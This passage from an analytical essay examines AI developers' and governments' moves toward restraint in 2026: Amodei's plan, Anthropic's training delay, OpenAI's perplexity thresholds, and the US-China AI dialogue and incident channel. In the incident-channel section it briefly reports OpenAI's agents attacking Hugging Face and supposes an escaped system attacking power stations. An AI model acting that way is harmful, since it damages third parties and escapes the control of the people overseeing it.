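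This is the clearest case of reciprocity among the companies. One made a commitment that it would keep whatever its rivals did, and its main rival matched it within hours. Both commitments were about visibility, though, and neither company promised to train more slowly. Amodei presents the evaluators as the way to verify any later promise about pace. That order is sensible because a promise to slow down is worth more once somebody can check it. Agreeing to slow down remains much harder, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

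Other executives offered support that required less of them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis backed the proposal. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his reply nor Altman's endorsed the whole plan.

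Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also make it harder for rivals to monitor each other's progress, because they learn most of what they know about one another's models from releases.

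Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If every developer waits until its own model is safe, a pact may be unnecessary. But a company bears only part of the harm its model could do, and it decides how long to wait with competitors close behind.

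### What the evaluators have been able to see

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI now helped with the work.

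A company let outsiders measure its pace and allowed the public, including its rivals, to learn that it had accelerated. A competitor could reasonably conclude from METR's figure either that slowing down was urgent or that it had to hurry.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give evaluators access, but thezvi judges that neither lets them see everything an employee would, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control, where an inspector learns more than whether the other side is complying. It has appeared between two American companies that both volunteered for inspection, and it would presumably be worse between Washington and Beijing.

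### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if safety work was not far enough along by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

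This delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, because Anthropic was not repairing the damage from an accident. The delay also didn't depend on what a rival did. But Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, so the delay fits its February policy of pausing only when it is ahead. Outsiders can't see whether a company has started pretraining, but evaluators with enough access could confirm that it hasn't.

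Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a smaller step given METR's estimate. A company that works at twice its old pace but stops completely for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, rather than stopping completely.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public. One day's trading in a new stock proves little, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not support the idea that investors will always punish a company that slows down.

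Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first would no longer apply if China paused too, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Without an answer, we don't know whether Amodei would prefer mutual restraint to advancing alone, or even to a careful race.

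### OpenAI's answer

Hours later OpenAI published its own statement, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, but it did not announce a matching delay. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested shared measures of progress on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

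OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although competitors could learn something from the figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

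The disclosure is another unilateral step, and Amodei welcomed it as progress towards a common measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several gaps. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki has admitted, and it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would verify compliance or set a penalty for companies that ignore a threshold.

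Amodei would use the law for these jobs. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The waiting period would bind competitors too, so a cautious company would no longer have to hold back alone, but it would not bind companies outside the law's reach.

### Chinese developers

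Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it would set itself. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments on matters such as testing and security. These promises don't depend on what rivals do, and rivals have no way under them to check whether they are kept.

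Chinese companies' release decisions have gone in the opposite direction from Musk's suggestion. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back if a later test finds a danger. But open release also makes Chinese models unusually easy to inspect. An American laboratory can run tests on Kimi K3 that no Chinese laboratory can run on a closed American model.

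The executives who backed Amodei's essay all work for American companies. Chinese developers had little reason to join them, because his plan did not offer equal restraint. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports tighter limits on chips and distillation. In effect, he wants America to slow down only as far as its lead allows, while those limits protect the lead. A Chinese company that paused in return would still face the limits.

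No Chinese developer is known to have announced a pause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Moonshot AI followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also released new models in the second half of the year. Chinese companies reveal less about their training than American ones do, so an unannounced pause could have gone unnoticed.

There is no sign yet that the American pauses let China catch up. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew in November, but the pauses were short, and their effect on releases may take months to appear.

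If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month American lead would shrink by about a quarter. So far, only Anthropic is known to have delayed training its next model without being forced to by an accident, and the consequences of that delay will not be visible until 2027.

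## What Washington and Beijing have done

Amodei's plan leaves any agreement with China to governments. By late November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow AI development.

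### Two small steps in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round.

That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance, but neither government had much reason to cheat. The United States had already adopted this policy for itself in 2022, and China would gain little by letting a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war. Even if both countries comply fully, we would learn little about whether they would keep promises that limit what they can build.

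### Chips and rare earths

Meanwhile, the two countries were using export controls against each other. The United States restricted chips and the tools for making them, while China restricted some minerals, including rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons.

| American move | Chinese reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: new limits on sales of advanced memory chips and chipmaking tools | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
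| April 2025: much higher tariffs | Tariffs, and export licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| September 2025: export blacklist extended to companies at least half owned by those already on it | Much wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | 10 days |

After the third exchange, Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and both backed down. America suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its latest rare-earth controls for the same period and paused its ban on the three minerals. America also suspended measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Xi warned at the meeting against "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation" and named AI as one area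 for cooperation.

American officials had long described export controls as security measures that they would not trade away. After Washington suspended one of them in return for rare earths, Beijing had reason to think it could bargain over others.

### Three summits in 2026

In May 2026 Trump became the first American president to visit China since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) said the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, while the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

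Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first concrete proposal on AI on 20 September, when he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

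Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term, for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

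China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November talks, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and extended the trade truce by two months.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

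Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

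It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks due by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the published accounts describe a conversation between the presidents.

### What the two governments have promised

| Promise | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments' September statements | Anything beyond an exchange of views |
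| An incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Which incidents count, and what to report |
| Exchanges on testing | Bessent's speech | Which tests, and what happens if a model fails |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview | What counts as "major" or as involvement |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's press conference | Nearly everything |

None of these promises limits training, compute or the release of models. The exchange on testing comes closest to restraint, but it falls well short of common tests, because nobody would have to withhold a model that failed. Bessent said only that he expected the exchange to happen.

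The military understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders could have put it in writing, since China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The American and Chinese texts of that declaration were almost identical, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026).

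Trump has repeatedly opposed slowing AI development, arguing that it would help China catch up. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reproduces the post. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). These remarks are easiest to reconcile with the guardrails if the guardrails would cover accidents and misuse but not the pace of development.

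In his reported remarks on AI at the September and November summits, Xi called for human control but did not address the pace of development. A country could meet that demand while developing AI as fast as possible. China News Service reported on 16 November that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called AI the common wealth of humanity, objected to closed, exclusive groups and urged countries to develop and govern AI together.

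Neither president is known to have offered to slow down if the other did. Such an offer would carry fairly little risk, since the other side would have to slow down too, and the rival would learn something about the preferences of the government making it. Without one, we can't distinguish a government that wants to race from one that would prefer mutual restraint but assumes its rival would refuse.

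### Making the incident channel work

The September agreement doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Liu Chong, a Chinese security analyst, has proposed that the two countries adopt shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. This would help officials decide in advance which events call for a message between technical staff and which call for a conversation between presidents.

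Analysts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A high threshold would spare both governments some embarrassment, but it would also exclude the near misses they could learn the most from.

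Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might learn about an escaped system only when its rival complained.

The channel could make restraint easier by reducing the damage from false alarms. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a system that then attacked American power stations. Washington might assume the Chinese state was responsible unless Beijing explained quickly. The explanation could be a lie, and the agreement gives neither side a way to check. If Beijing honestly described what the system did, it would also reveal to Washington what the system can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends partly on how well it protects such information.

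He also thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but China has withheld communication at such times before. It suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after America shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing again withholds communication as a punishment, the channel could be unavailable in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

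### A first step or near the limit?

Some analysts see the channel as a beginning. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar argument about trade, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that starting with relatively easy subjects can build trust.

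Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. According to VOA, he thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. America is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

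McGuire's argument seems to conflict with that of Goldstein and Salib, who expect near-parity to make a truce more attractive. They focus mainly on the leader's fears, while he focuses on the follower's hopes. A six-month gap may be small enough to encourage China and still large enough that America wants to protect its lead.

Between September and November, the promises expanded from an exchange of views to cover testing methods, military decisions and guardrails, and Trump went from wanting to leave AI alone to announcing joint rules for it. This fits the hopeful reading. But the additions were spoken rather than written, the details came from the American side, and none of them required either country to give anything up, so they don't contradict McGuire's view.

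A government would provide better evidence by doing something to its own disadvantage, such as reporting an embarrassing incident that the other had not discovered or sharing test results for a model that its companies had not yet released. Neither government is known to have done either of these things.

The process also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has about two years left in office, and American politics could shift in either direction after that. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development, while many others in both parties want tighter controls on China. Officials who expect the next president to abandon an understanding have less reason to make sacrifices for it now.

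### Does the trade truce show reciprocity?

In the models, a player using tit-for-tat holds back because the other side would retaliate, so reciprocity always involves some leverage. The practical question is whether each side responds to restraint with restraint, or holds back only when its rival can hurt it.

The 2025 truce looks more like the second. Both governments backed down after each had shown that it could damage the other's industries, and China's last reply was much broader than the rule that provoked it. They also disagreed about who had started it, because Washington presented its ownership rule as closing a loophole, while Beijing saw it as a new attack only weeks after trade talks. When two tit-for-tat players disagree about what counts as a breach, each can believe it is only responding to the other.

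The United States still considers the exchange at the centre of the truce incomplete. In September, 11 months after the deal, the White House said that the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

Both countries are also trying to become less vulnerable to each other. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own chip industry. That month Washington signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. If these efforts succeed, each side will have less power to punish the other. In the earlier arithmetic, a trade penalty worth 1.0 a year deterred a breach as long as the breach had less than about a 76% chance of bringing a decisive lead. If greater self-sufficiency halved the penalty, that threshold would fall to about 71%. With no trade penalty, it would be 65%.

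Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in America. It took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, and Xi said the two countries should manage their differences and prevent escalation.

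China therefore held back at first, whereas in 2025 it had replied within days. One reason may be that Beijing didn't regard the rule as Trump's own choice. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials blamed divisions within his administration, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Players in laboratory games similarly often didn't retaliate against a partner's first defection when it might have been an accident.

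But China may have been waiting. It could avoid a rupture before the December summit in Miami and still retaliate in the new year. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later in November, and the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects that new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also lists an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as dangers.

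The truce is evidence that these two governments can respond to each other quickly and then step back, though it worked under favourable conditions. Companies can obey an export rule only if the government publishes it, so the other side sees a breach at once. The government can also cancel the rule easily. The other side would not see a secret training run, and the government that carried it out could not give back what it had learned.

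### What chip controls and accusations of copying do to incentives

American chip controls both help and hurt the prospects for a pause. They limit China's compute, which in Gan's model gives the United States more time to detect and respond to a Chinese breach. But they also make an agreement less attractive to China, because it would be promising to stay behind while the controls remained in force.

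Washington could ease this problem by offering better chips in return for restraint, but so far it has not. The September talks left chips out, perhaps because including them would have doomed the proposal for a warning channel. When Trump did loosen the controls, Brookings notes, he asked for a share of the sales revenue. In November he suggested that China might get to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If China expects to get the chips by waiting, it has no reason to offer anything for them.

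Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks America wants to manage the risks of AI jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. That is a fair description of the record so far. China has long resisted a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. According to the same article, three-way arms talks are neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing could easily raise the same objection to a cap on AI.

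The controls may also make China harder to monitor. America can learn much about Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre because the owner needs American suppliers. If the November rule pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips in data centres in China, American officials will lose some of that information. The rule would still reduce China's compute in the short term, so it could extend America's lead while weakening its monitoring.

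Accusations that Chinese developers distil American models make restraint more difficult. Successful copying weakens the incentive to race because it raises the value of second place. In the example used for RAND's model (A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and k = 1), a country that accelerates alone gains 2 at a cost of 1. If copying raised the value of second place from 2 to 7, the gain would be only 0.75, less than the cost, and neither country would want to accelerate while the other held back. Preventing distillation would strengthen the incentive to race.

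A longer lead would give America more room to slow down safely, which is why Amodei wants tighter limits on distillation. This would work only if America used the extra time for caution, which the Trump administration has not promised to do. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to stay ahead because a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that reason for speed would apply however long the lead became.

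Washington and Beijing also lack shared evidence about the accusations. Beijing denies them, and the companies that hold the records of who queried their models have a stake in the dispute. If Washington tightens chip controls as a punishment, Chinese officials who believe the denial will see an unprovoked attack. In laboratory experiments, shared reports seemed to help players cooperate, even when some of the reports were wrong. The two governments could try something similar by examining a few suspected cases together, which would reveal much less than inspecting an AI laboratory.
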